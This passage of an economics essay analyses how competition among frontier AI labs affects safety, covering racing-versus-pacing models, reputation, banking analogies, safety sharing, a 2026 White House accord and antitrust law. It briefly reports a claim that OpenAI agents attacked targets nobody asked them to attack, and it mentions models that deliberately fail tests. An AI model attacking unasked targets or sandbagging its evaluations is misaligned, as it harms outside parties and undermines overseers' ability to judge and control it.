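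Next, suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a delay. Whoever stops first then falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can sustain itself, and disaster is certain. In a version with a constant hazard λ, this can happen when the average delay exceeds

(λ − α + β) / (*r*α)

where α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and *r* is the discount rate. With α at 0.5, β at 0.25, *r* at 0.1 and a hazard of 1, which means a 63 percent chance of disaster each year, the limit is 15 years. At a hazard of 0.55, it is six years. Greater danger makes firms willing to stop even when news travels slowly.

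This assumes that each firm is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for a rival that will never stop. If the firms trust each other too little, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If news takes a year on average and the hazard is 1, a firm must think there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival is rational. At a hazard of 0.55, the minimum rises to about 30 percent, because a less dangerous race gives firms less reason to stop.

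Faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date. Each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and it loses less by doing so if it can find out sooner. But if detection is fast enough, a firm can gain by stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

For example, suppose the hazard is 1 and the chance that the rival is rational is about 8 percent. If news takes more than 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between seven and 28 months, they always race forever. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile. Faster news can prevent the firms from stopping in this way only when the chance of a rational rival is between about 7 and 12 percent, so this is a poor argument against inspections in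 general.

The kind of information rivals have about each other also matters. Fiala and Suetens (2025), in *Transparency and cooperation in repeated dilemma games*, combined results from 89 experimental studies and found that showing players what everyone earned reduced cooperation. Labs trying to hold each other back need to see each other's training, but seeing each other's profits could make them less likely to cooperate.

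The model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If an existing AI system could cause a disaster at any time, a firm would weigh the profit from continuing against only the *increase* in danger. A severe but constant danger would then give it no reason to stop. Firms already facing a high risk have less future profit to protect, so they may race for longer.

### Two firms that can slow down and speed up

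In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger persists and that firms can change speed at any time. They compare the most advanced firm's capability with a safety threshold, the level that safety research and institutions can handle. The threshold rises at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while the most advanced firm's capability is above the threshold.

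In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. A leader exactly at the safety threshold moves at the threshold's speed, and a leader somewhat above it may pause until safety catches up. Once the firms are level, they advance together with the threshold. But if the leader is already far above the threshold, it would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing and the firms may never start pacing each other.

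What the firms do depends on the hazard above the threshold. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is constant, there are three regions:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing cannot last.
- Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, they may either race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing remains an equilibrium, but both firms racing no matter what does not.

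In the middle region, both firms would usually prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one example, if the leader slowed down until its rival caught up and the rival kept racing, the leader would earn 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, and that small loss is enough to keep both racing.

The formulas also show how the winner's prize changes a duopoly. In both markets below, each firm's profit grows 10 percent a year when the two firms progress together. The markets differ in how much a firm gains at its rival's expense. Safety advances at half of top speed, and firms discount the future at 15 percent a year.

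| | Small prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (α) | 15% a year | 60% a year |
| Rate at which its rival's progress lowers it (β) | 5% a year | 50% a year |
| Hazard needed for pacing to be possible | 5% a year | 5% a year |
| Hazard needed to rule out constant racing | 7.5% a year | 30% a year |
| Longest time a model can stay hidden if pacing is to last, at a hazard of 6% | 4.9 years | 4.7 months |

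Pacing is still possible when the prize is larger, but it is much more fragile. At a hazard of 20 percent a year, both firms might still race forever if the prize is large, but not if it is small.

The last row comes from a version in which a model affects profits and danger, and becomes visible to the rival, only some time after the lab has built it. A lab can use this delay to race in secret and gain a lead that it can keep once its rival responds. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing therefore lasts only if the delay is short enough. When the danger is very high, pacing can survive any delay. But both labs racing is also a possible outcome, however short the delay and however high the danger.

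In this model, faster safety progress lowers the hazard needed for pacing. If safety moved at 80 percent of top speed instead of half, the hazard in the table would fall from 5 percent a year to 2 percent. But the firms do not choose how fast safety advances, so we can't use the model to predict whether a truce would lead them to spend more on safety.

The firms still count only their own losses, so at a hazard of 4 percent a year, those in the table choose to race no matter how many people a disaster would kill.

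### The call to pace the frontier

Several lab leaders have described a problem much like the one in these models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, they said that slowing down would probably be better for everyone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Fudenberg and Koh recount that when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would favor a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." The podcast The AI Daily Brief quotes him explaining that geopolitical adversaries are building the same technology at a similar pace.

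In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026).

Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that labs use the time for safety work. His plan has three steps:

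1. Each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals. In the theoretical models, this is the right place to begin, because evaluators who report on a lab's unreleased models shorten the time in which it could race unseen. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using evaluators for this reason. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk all voiced support for pacing. A promise to slow down if others do is also the kind of strategy that could sustain a truce. Lawfare describes a statement in which one leading lab says it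 expects it would slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Critics see Anthropic as protecting its lead. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that he wanted strict rules to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Karpf, who for similar reasons objects to letting the labs set the pace, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay taking the company public. Albergotti's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) also points to commercial motives. The investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, among others, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.

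The suspicion is reasonable, but it does not show that a truce would fail. Firms in these models hold back because it is profitable, and a leader that benefits from a speed limit has a reason to keep to it. But the leader might design the limit to keep rivals down instead of keeping people safe, or abandon it once it starts to cost money. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

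Karpf's objection to the evaluators is harder to answer. Supervisors work inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators without that backing may depend on the lab they evaluate for money, or earn so much less than its staff that they apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. If a lab can dismiss its evaluators, its rivals have little reason to believe their reports, and detection is no faster than before.

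There is also no agreed speed to monitor. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means or how it would work. Larsen and Dean (2026) have since offered a concrete version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Labs would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share going to capability research. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to negotiate a more lasting agreement. For two labs watching each other, the audit may be as valuable as the cap, since it would reveal a change in a rival's priorities before any new model appeared.

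### What could break a truce between two labs

Two labs that hold each other back can still lose their lead to a third. If they slow to half speed while a lab three months behind continues at full speed, it will catch up in six months. After that, their restraint no longer lowers the danger, because the danger depends on the most advanced lab. The third lab might also slow down a little, as rivals do in Gan's model when one of three labs holds back, but it would still gain on them.

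Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are all close enough to the two leaders to threaten a truce between them. A third lab does much less damage to the truce if it joins and lets the others monitor it than if it stays out. If it joins, the textbook threshold for sustaining the truce rises only from 0.5 to 0.67.

Open-weight models are harder to include in an agreement to pause, because no one can hold back a model after people have downloaded it. The best of them are only a few months behind, so two labs that paused for long would also lose much of the premium they charge. How quickly they lost it would depend on how the followers improve. Some rely on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and would slow down when the leaders did. Others do their own research and would keep improving. But open-weight competition also makes cheating on the agreement less rewarding,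 because a lab that got ahead would have less to gain.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, also thinks the United States can accept a slowdown, because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a few months' delay in research would not remove that.

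Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. Suppose the United States has nine times as much computing power as China, split equally among four labs. Each lab would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. If a lab used only a third of its share for capability research, it would have 0.75 times as much for that research as a Chinese project that used everything for it. The American advantage can therefore disappear when we compare individual labs, although the Chinese project would have to give up serving customers.

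How much a Chinese lead would matter is disputed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. In China, the call for pacing has been described as a "Cold War tactic," according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. What two American labs believe matters most, because if both expect a Chinese lab to overtake them, neither has much reason to reward the other's restraint.

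Unequal positions can also break a truce. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion*, describe it as conventional wisdom that firms collude more easily when they are few and similar. Under the textbook condition, a firm with a share *s* of the profits cooperates only if its discount factor δ is at least 1 − *s*. If two firms split the market 70 to 30, the smaller one needs a discount factor of at least 0.7, compared with about 0.67 for each of three equal firms.

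The leading lab may be the one that resists a speed limit. The pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* requires the leader to let its rival catch up, and a leader that is far enough ahead may prefer to keep racing. Freezing both labs in their current positions would suit the leader better, but the follower would have to accept second place. Labs also restrain each other much less reliably when either might go out of business. A lab with only a 50 percent chance of surviving to the next period without a breakthrough has a discount factor of at most 0.5, so it can barely cooperate even in an equal duopoly.

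Cooperation is hardest to sustain when a final step settles the race. If a lab's discount factor is 0.9 and there is a chance *h* each period that someone wins permanently, its effective discount factor is 0.9(1 − *h*). Two labs can then cooperate only if *h* is at most 44 percent, and five labs only if it is at most 11 percent. The problem is worse if everyone knows which step is the last. No lab can punish cheating at that step, so each expects the other to cheat. Each then has nothing to lose by cheating one step earlier, and the same reasoning can undo the truce all the way back to the first step.

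Profits in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models change gradually with each firm's progress, so neither model contains such a step. In practice, labs are unlikely to know exactly when the last step will come, which gives a truce some chance of lasting. It would be most likely to fail when one lab believed that its next model could improve itself without help.

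## Profits, reputation and who pays for harm

A firm may also take care without any understanding with its rivals, because a bad product would put its profits at risk. If so, market power helps safety by giving a firm money for testing and profits to protect. The price war between OpenAI and Anthropic would then be bad for safety, because it reduces both.

### The profit that keeps a seller honest

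Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will keep its promises about quality if no court enforces them. In their model, customers can't judge a product before buying it, but they warn each other about bad ones, and none of them buys again from a firm caught cheating. This punishment fails if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because the firm then earns no profit by staying honest and loses nothing when its customers leave. To get good quality, customers must pay more than cost, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to protection money.

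The extra amount depends on how soon customers notice cheating, as Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, worked out. Suppose customers notice after *T* periods and the interest rate is *r* per period. A firm that cheats saves money on each sale for *T* periods, then loses its profit margin on every later sale. It stays honest if its margin is at least

((1 + *r*)*ᵀ* − 1) × the saving from cheating

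If cheating saves $4 a sale and the interest rate is 10 percent, the profit margin needed to deter it is $0.40 a sale when customers notice after one period, $2.44 after five and $6.37 after ten. Deterring harms that are slow to appear therefore requires much larger profits.

Customers may never discover some faults. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of what buyers find hard to judge even after purchase. The margin in this example has to be $4 if customers have a 10 percent chance of noticing a fault in each period, and $40 if they have a 1 percent chance.

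A growing firm needs a lower margin to stay careful, because it has more future sales to lose. If sales rise by 5 percent a period, the margin needed for a five-period delay falls from $2.44 to about $1.05. AI sales have grown much faster than that, which may have kept labs careful even when their margins were thin. If growth slows, as it did among Ramp's customers in October, labs have less reason to be careful.

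Klein and Leffler also count as collateral any money a firm can't recover once its customers leave, including money committed in long contracts with suppliers. Anthropic and OpenAI would still owe what they have committed to spend on computing if they lost their customers, although they could probably rent out some of the capacity. These bills can also make a lab desperate for revenue now. A lab that doubts it will survive cares less about future sales, as it would if interest rates were higher.

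### When customers have nowhere to go

A large margin restrains a firm only if customers would leave. Suppose half of them stay at the same price after learning that the product is worse, because switching is expensive or the alternatives are poor. If customers notice after one period, the margin needed to keep the firm honest rises from $0.40 to $4.80. If only a fifth would leave, it rises to $18.

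Market power therefore has two opposite effects, raising the margin but making customers less likely to leave. The example below uses invented margins and departures to show how these effects combine when customers take five periods to notice.

| Market | Margin per sale | Customers who would leave | Margin needed for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar labs in a price war | $1 | All | $2.44 |
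| Two labs with somewhat different products | $5 | 90% | $3.16 |
| One lab | $10 | 20% | $28.21 |

Two similar labs have too little profit at stake to keep them honest, and a single lab would keep most of its profit whatever it did. A stable duopoly can do better than either, provided that its labs earn a decent margin and customers can switch easily.

### Whose wishes a seller follows

Reputation concerns whether a firm delivers the quality it promised. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence examined how much quality a monopolist would choose to offer in the first place. That choice depends on the customers closest to giving up the product, because they limit how far the firm can raise its price.

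Suppose a lab charges all its subscribers the same price, and extra safety work would cost it $10 a month per subscriber. The average subscriber values that work at $26 a month, but those closest to canceling value it at $2. The lab can't raise its price by more than $2 without losing them, so it doesn't do the work. If those closest to canceling valued the work at $15 and the average subscriber at $6, the lab would do it even though it cost more than it was worth to subscribers on average.

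*Quality and Imperfect Competition* (Gaudin, 2022) restates the general result that, for a given number of sales, a monopolist supplies too little quality if the customers who would pay most for the product also care most about improving it, and too much if they care least. Hospitals and banks probably get more from AI than casual users do and lose more from its errors, which suggests that a single lab would supply too little quality.

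A second firm can make this better or worse. In one of Gaudin's examples, when a firm raises its product's quality, customers will pay more for that product and somewhat more for its rival's. If the second effect is 40 percent as strong as the first, a monopolist selling both products chooses a quality of 0.7, which is also best for society at that level of sales. Two competing firms choose only 0.5, because neither counts the benefit to the other.

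AI safety could work this way if one lab's accidents put people off AI in general. If customers instead moved to the other lab after an accident, each lab would have a stronger reason to be careful, and competition could even push quality above the best level.

A lab pays for safety research once and can then use the results in every copy of its model. *Screening in digital monopolies* (Dall'Ara and Sartori, 2026) studies products with this cost structure. The seller pays to develop its best version and can make worse versions for free by removing features. A monopolist invests too little in the best version, then sells degraded copies to customers who would pay less. In the paper's example, the best version has 65 percent of the ideal quality, and 19 percent of buyers receive a worse version.

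In the model, competition makes the investment problem worse but gives more buyers the full version. Firms pay for quality before they compete on price, and only the firm with the best product makes any money, so each invests cautiously. The winner must then supply for free any quality that a rival could also offer. The model assumes an extreme form of price competition, and two labs with different strengths would both keep some profit.

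### Banks with something to lose

Economists have tested the link between profits and caution most thoroughly in banking. A bank's charter is its license to operate, and its charter value is what its future profits are worth. A bank loses its charter if it fails, so a valuable charter gives it a reason to avoid risk.

Suppose a bank makes safe loans, and its future profits are worth $100 million, which is called its charter value. Risky loans would raise this year's expected profit by $15 million but carry a 20 percent chance of ruining the bank. The expected loss of charter value is $20 million, so the bank stays with safe loans. If competition halves its profits, its charter value falls to $50 million and the expected loss to $10 million. The bank now makes the risky loans because the expected gain exceeds its own expected loss. It does so even if the loans are worse overall, since depositors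 or their insurer bear much of the loss when it fails.

Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz build a model on this argument in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation*. They find that requiring banks to put up more of their own money gives the banks more to lose from a gamble, but the requirement is costly, so it also lowers their future profits and therefore their charter value. They recommend adding a ceiling on the interest that banks pay depositors, so that banks can't compete away the profits that make them careful. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on price cutting, which would make customers pay for the added caution.

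Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested the idea on American banks, which had begun to fail more often in the 1980s. According to Hellmann and colleagues, Keeley found a direct relationship among reforms that increased competition, falling charter values and rising failures. The American savings and loan crisis, which followed the end of limits on deposit rates, cost an estimated $180 billion.

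In *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (2003; journal version 2005), De Nicolo and Boyd objected that this line of research had led regulators to encourage mergers. They argued that a bank with little competition charges more for loans. Its borrowers then keep less of what they earn from safe projects, so they try riskier ones and default more often. The bank can therefore end up with riskier loans without meaning to. By analogy, a dominant lab that charged high fees could leave the companies building on its models with less profit to protect, and so less reason to be careful.

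A second paper, *Bank Risk-Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal, 2006), examined about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 other countries. In both groups, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. This did not settle the dispute, because concentrated markets may differ from competitive ones in other ways that affect risk.

*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) avoids this problem by comparing otherwise similar nineteenth-century American towns just above and just below 6,000 inhabitants. Opening a national bank in the larger towns required twice as much capital. Where entry was cheaper, banks lent more and the local economy grew more, but banks also took more risk and were more likely to default. The United States had no federal deposit insurance then, so insurance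 can't explain the result.

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, by Havránek and Žigraiová, combines 598 estimates from 31 studies and finds little relationship between competition and stability on average. The estimates varied systematically with how researchers defined competition and stability. Competition also seems to increase risk-taking more in countries with generous deposit insurance, where others cover more of the losses. This matters for AI because a lab's worst accidents would mostly harm people outside the lab. Still, the banking evidence is too mixed to show that protecting labs' profits would make the labs much safer.

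### Labs and the companies that build on their models

Many companies put a lab's model inside their own products, so either the lab or the company can pay to make it safer. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies whose chatbot might give bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The lab first decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add its own training before competing for customers. The agency, not the lab, pays for the chatbot's mistakes.

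An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Because each agency ignores the sales its rivals lose, agencies invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit. For example, suppose two agencies offer close substitutes (0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical), and mistakes become rarer with the square root of the amount of training data. Each agency then uses about 41 percent more safety data than would maximize the industry's profit.

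Adding agencies can make each chatbot less safe. With five agencies instead of two in the same example, each uses about 26 percent less safety data, because it has fewer sales and gains less from preventing mistakes. Competition can still push safety above the level the industry would prefer, which is even lower in this example.

The lab's safety training improves every agency's chatbot at once, but the lab recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If bargaining gives it half of the gain, it may collect only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. That figure assumes subscription fees, some safety training by the agencies, and a benefit to them that grows with the square root of the lab's data. The agencies would pay for more data if they acted together, but each negotiates alone.

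A lab with more bargaining power gets more of the benefit and so invests more in safety. This is an argument for a dominant lab, since customers who can threaten to switch to a rival will usually negotiate lower fees. But a minimum safety requirement could also raise the lab's investment without giving it more bargaining power. In the model, such a requirement never reduces total safety investment, although one that is too strict could make the lab leave the market.

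Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that labs can reduce with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. It leaves out catastrophes, whose harm would fall largely on people who pay neither the lab nor the agency.

### Whether buyers pay for safety

All these incentives depend on customers wanting safety and recognizing it. Spending in 2026 is consistent with some demand for safety. Anthropic, which presents itself as a careful lab, has overtaken OpenAI in sales to companies. But Anthropic's models were also ahead in software engineering for part of 2026, so companies may have chosen them for their ability.

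Many customers also choose on price, or to avoid depending on one provider. Isolating demand for safety would require two models with the same capability and price but clearly different safety records, and buyers who knew those records. Even then, a company might pay extra for a model that protects the company's data and files, but not for one that refuses to help a stranger build a weapon.

### Harm to people who are not customers

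Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million. Customers would pay $2 million for the protection it gives them, and it would save the industry $6 million in lost profits and the public $30 million in harm. The total benefit is $38 million, but a lab with no rivals would gain only $8 million of that, so it wouldn't buy the safeguard. In a duopoly, each lab would gain even less from buying it, because some of the profits saved would be its rival's, unless the safeguard also attracted customers from the rival.

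Reputation doesn't close the gap, because customers who aren't harmed may never learn that others were, or may not care enough to leave. Liability can make either kind of firm pay, at the ratio that Choi and colleagues derived, but only up to what the firm is worth. A lab worth $1 trillion can lose at most 1 percent of the cost of a $100 trillion disaster, and a merged lab worth $3 trillion could lose 3 percent. Going from two labs to one therefore barely changes how much of such a disaster the owners would pay for.

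### What restrains a single winner

A lab with a secure lead can afford to delay a release. If a new model would add $5 billion a year to its profits, holding it back for three months of testing would cost $1.25 billion. If a lab still competing for the lead made the same delay, and this lowered its chance of winning a $90 billion-a-year prize by ten percentage points, the delay would cost it $9 billion a year on average. The secure lab also has a large charter value (the value of its expected future profits), which a disaster could destroy. These advantages are strongest for dangers that could ruin the lab itself.

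They don't guarantee that the lab will use its time well. It could delay a release without testing more, and customers who objected would have no other supplier. It could also start racing again if a challenger appeared. Outside pressure would have to come mainly from government, whose job is harder when there is only one firm to watch.

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed that regulators judge each monopoly by the performance of similar firms elsewhere, which economists call yardstick competition. If two water companies serve different cities, the regulator sets the price in the first city according to the second company's costs, and vice versa. If the first company cuts its costs from $100 million to $80 million, it keeps the $20 million, because its own costs don't affect its price. If it becomes wasteful, it can't pass the expense on to its customers. In England and Wales,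 the authorities can block a merger between water companies if it would leave the regulator with too few to compare.

The same method could help with AI safety. If one lab says that no safeguard can stop more than 70 percent of attempts at misuse, and another stops 95 percent in the same test, the regulator knows that the first could do better. With a single lab, the regulator can't easily tell a difficult problem from a neglected one. A second lab helps most if its technology is similar enough for a fair comparison, although that similarity can also make both labs rush. The two labs could also agree to keep the standard low, and experiments on collusion suggest that this is easier for two labs than for a larger group.

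A government that relies on one lab may hesitate to punish it. Hellmann and colleagues report an argument that formal deposit insurance makes little difference, since governments rescue banks in a crisis anyway. If hospitals, banks and the armed forces all depended on one lab's models, the lab could expect to be rescued too. A threat to shut it down would be hard to believe, and the regulator might need the lab's own staff and models to understand what the lab was doing.

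A single dominant lab could also be dangerous even if its models worked as intended. A firm with sole control of the most capable AI could use it to influence elections, break into rivals' computers or help a small group take control of a government. Better testing for accidents would not prevent this, because the harm would come from deliberate use. Forethought treats concentrated power as a central objection to a single Western AGI project.

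A second lab of similar ability would be more likely to detect such an attempt, and customers and officials could turn to it for help. It offers less protection if it is far behind, if the two labs lobby together, or if its own leaders want the same kind of power. A slow, secure monopolist might cause fewer accidents than two racing labs but still be more dangerous overall, depending on how likely its leaders are to abuse their position and whether anyone outside the lab could stop them.

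## Sharing safety findings and setting joint rules under competition law

A single lab can pass a safety finding from one team to another, but rival labs have to decide whether to tell each other. Competition law also limits what rivals can agree on.

### When rivals do more research together

In 1988, Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin worked out when two competing firms would do more research if they planned it jointly. In their model, each firm first pays for research that lowers its costs, then chooses how much to sell. Its rival also gets some of the saving for free, for instance through published papers or departing staff. If a firm's research cuts its own costs by $1 a unit and its rival's by 40 cents, the spillover, β, is 0.4.

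The research affects the rival in two opposite ways. Suppose the price falls by $1 for every extra unit the two firms sell. When one firm's costs fall by $1, it sells more, the price drops, and the rival sells a third of a unit less. When the rival's own costs fall by $1, the rival sells two thirds of a unit more. The research therefore changes the rival's sales by

(2β − 1) / 3

A firm's research helps its rival if β is above one half and hurts it if β is below. A firm deciding alone ignores this effect, but two firms maximizing their joint profit take it into account, so they do more research than separate firms when spillovers are large and less when they are small.

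In the example below, the price is $100 minus total output, each unit costs $50 to make before any research, and cutting that cost by *x* dollars takes 2*x*² dollars of research.

| Share of the saving that reaches the rival | Cost cut from each firm's research, planned separately | Cost cut from each firm's research, planned jointly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $6.25 | $2.94 |
| 25% | $5.53 | $3.80 |
| 50% | $4.76 | $4.76 |
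| 75% | $3.95 | $5.86 |
| 100% | $3.13 | $7.14 |

Sharing results without planning together does not speed up progress here. Firms that share everything but set their budgets separately each cut their costs by $3.13 through their own work and by another $3.13 through their rival's. The total is the same $6.25 reduction they would have achieved by working in secret, but at a quarter of the expense. If they also plan their budgets jointly, each firm's costs fall by $14.29.

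### Safety findings and the winner's prize

Much depends on whether a safety finding also shows how to build a better product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research. It also made chatbots much more useful, so a lab that shared a method like this would improve its rival's product. The threshold of one half then applies, as it does to any commercial research. Labs that could keep such methods secret would probably do less of this research if they planned it jointly.

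A rival can learn little about building a better model from a list of prompts that get past a model's safeguards against bioweapons requests. Blocking those prompts also wins a lab few customers, so it takes few sales from the rival. The rival therefore benefits even if only a little of the work reaches it, and joint research should raise effort however much of the work labs would otherwise learn from each other.

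A larger prize for winning makes labs less willing to share safety findings that also reveal how they train their models. Suppose a lab discovers how to tell when a model is deliberately failing its tests. Telling its rival would lower the chance of a catastrophe that ruins both labs by 0.1 percentage points. If the lab's future profits are worth $500 billion, this reduction in risk is worth $500 million to the lab. But the explanation would also reveal part of its training method and lower its chance of winning by one percentage point. That expected loss is $100 million if the prize is $10 billion, so the lab shares, but $900 million if the prize is $90 billion, so it doesn't. If the lab could explain the test without revealing the training method, it would share in both cases.

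A lab may withhold even a finding that reveals no capability if the danger threatens only its rival. In a winner-take-all contest, the lab could win the whole market if a fault forced the rival to withdraw its model, and warning the rival would give up that chance. In a stable duopoly, the lab would gain much less from the withdrawal because the rival would be back in a few months.

In the linear model with *n* firms, one firm's research changes each rival's sales by (2β − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is positive only if β is above one half, however many firms there are. The number of labs matters more when a finding protects everyone. Suppose a safeguard costs $1.5 billion to develop and would save each lab $1 billion in expected losses. Two labs could split the cost and each come out $250 million ahead. Neither would pay for it alone, so neither can get it for free by refusing to contribute.

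Five labs could each pay $300 million for a shared safeguard and come out $700 million ahead. But if one refused, the other four would still find it worth building, and the fifth could use it for free if they published it. Each lab therefore has reason to leave the work to the others, and if enough of them do, the safeguard doesn't get built. So although more labs gain more in total from cooperating, cooperation is harder to arrange. Secrets are also harder to keep in a larger group. If each rival told about a method for bypassing safeguards has an independent 5 percent chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is 5 percent with one rival and about 19 percent with four.

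### What the labs share

American labs share safety findings mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the members announced an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities. A lab loses little by reporting a vulnerability, but reporting a new capability may show rivals what they could build next.

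Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that very few details of how the sharing works are public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members share important findings or mostly routine ones. Felstead also thinks a forum suits general principles, joint policy statements and some exchange of information, whereas two labs dealing directly can make binding commitments and exchange technical expertise hands-on.

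In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70 percent of questions in some tests of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more errors.

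This exchange fits the theory well. Each lab learned how the other's finished models behaved, not how the other had trained them, so neither gave up much of a lead. It also gave an embarrassing result to a rival with a reason to publish it. But the tests covered models already on sale, the least useful ones to test for preventing a dangerous release. Relations between the two labs also remained competitive. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken its terms of service.

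### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

More labs made commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

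1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and sees that the company acts on them.

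The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the one-page document "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start."

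The accord is voluntary. Gan points out that it sets no penalties, does not mention the speed of development and does not require companies to publish their audits. The text says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law later, but Gan notes that even this would leave each lab free to choose its own speed.

The accord also does little to spread safety findings. Each of the four layers operates within a single company, so an auditor who discovers that a safeguard fails tells that company's board, not its rivals, whose models may have the same weakness. Only the regular meetings bring the companies together. The signatories also differ slightly from the members of the Frontier Model Forum. xAI and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the Forum members Felstead lists, while Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign.

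### What American law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A lab that decides on its own to slow down does not break it, and neither do two labs that only watch and respond to each other, as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's models. However, evidence of private talks could persuade a court that the labs had made an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also acted against firms for inviting rivals to collude, even though the rivals did not respond. Those cases involved private commercial offers, so a public promise to slow down if others do is probably safer, but not free of risk.

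How courts treat an agreement depends on what the firms agreed to do. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are illegal per se, meaning that the firms cannot defend them by showing that they did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The challenger must first show that the agreement harms competition. The firms can then show that it also has benefits for competition, such as a better product. The challenger can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefits.

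A promise to delay new models could look like a limit on output, which is the first concern on Felstead's list, and the labs' good intentions might not protect them. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978. Congress had already decided in favor of competition, so the engineers could not justify their agreement by saying that competition was unsafe. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would make much the same argument. A joint testing program has a better defense, because reliable tests help customers choose between products.

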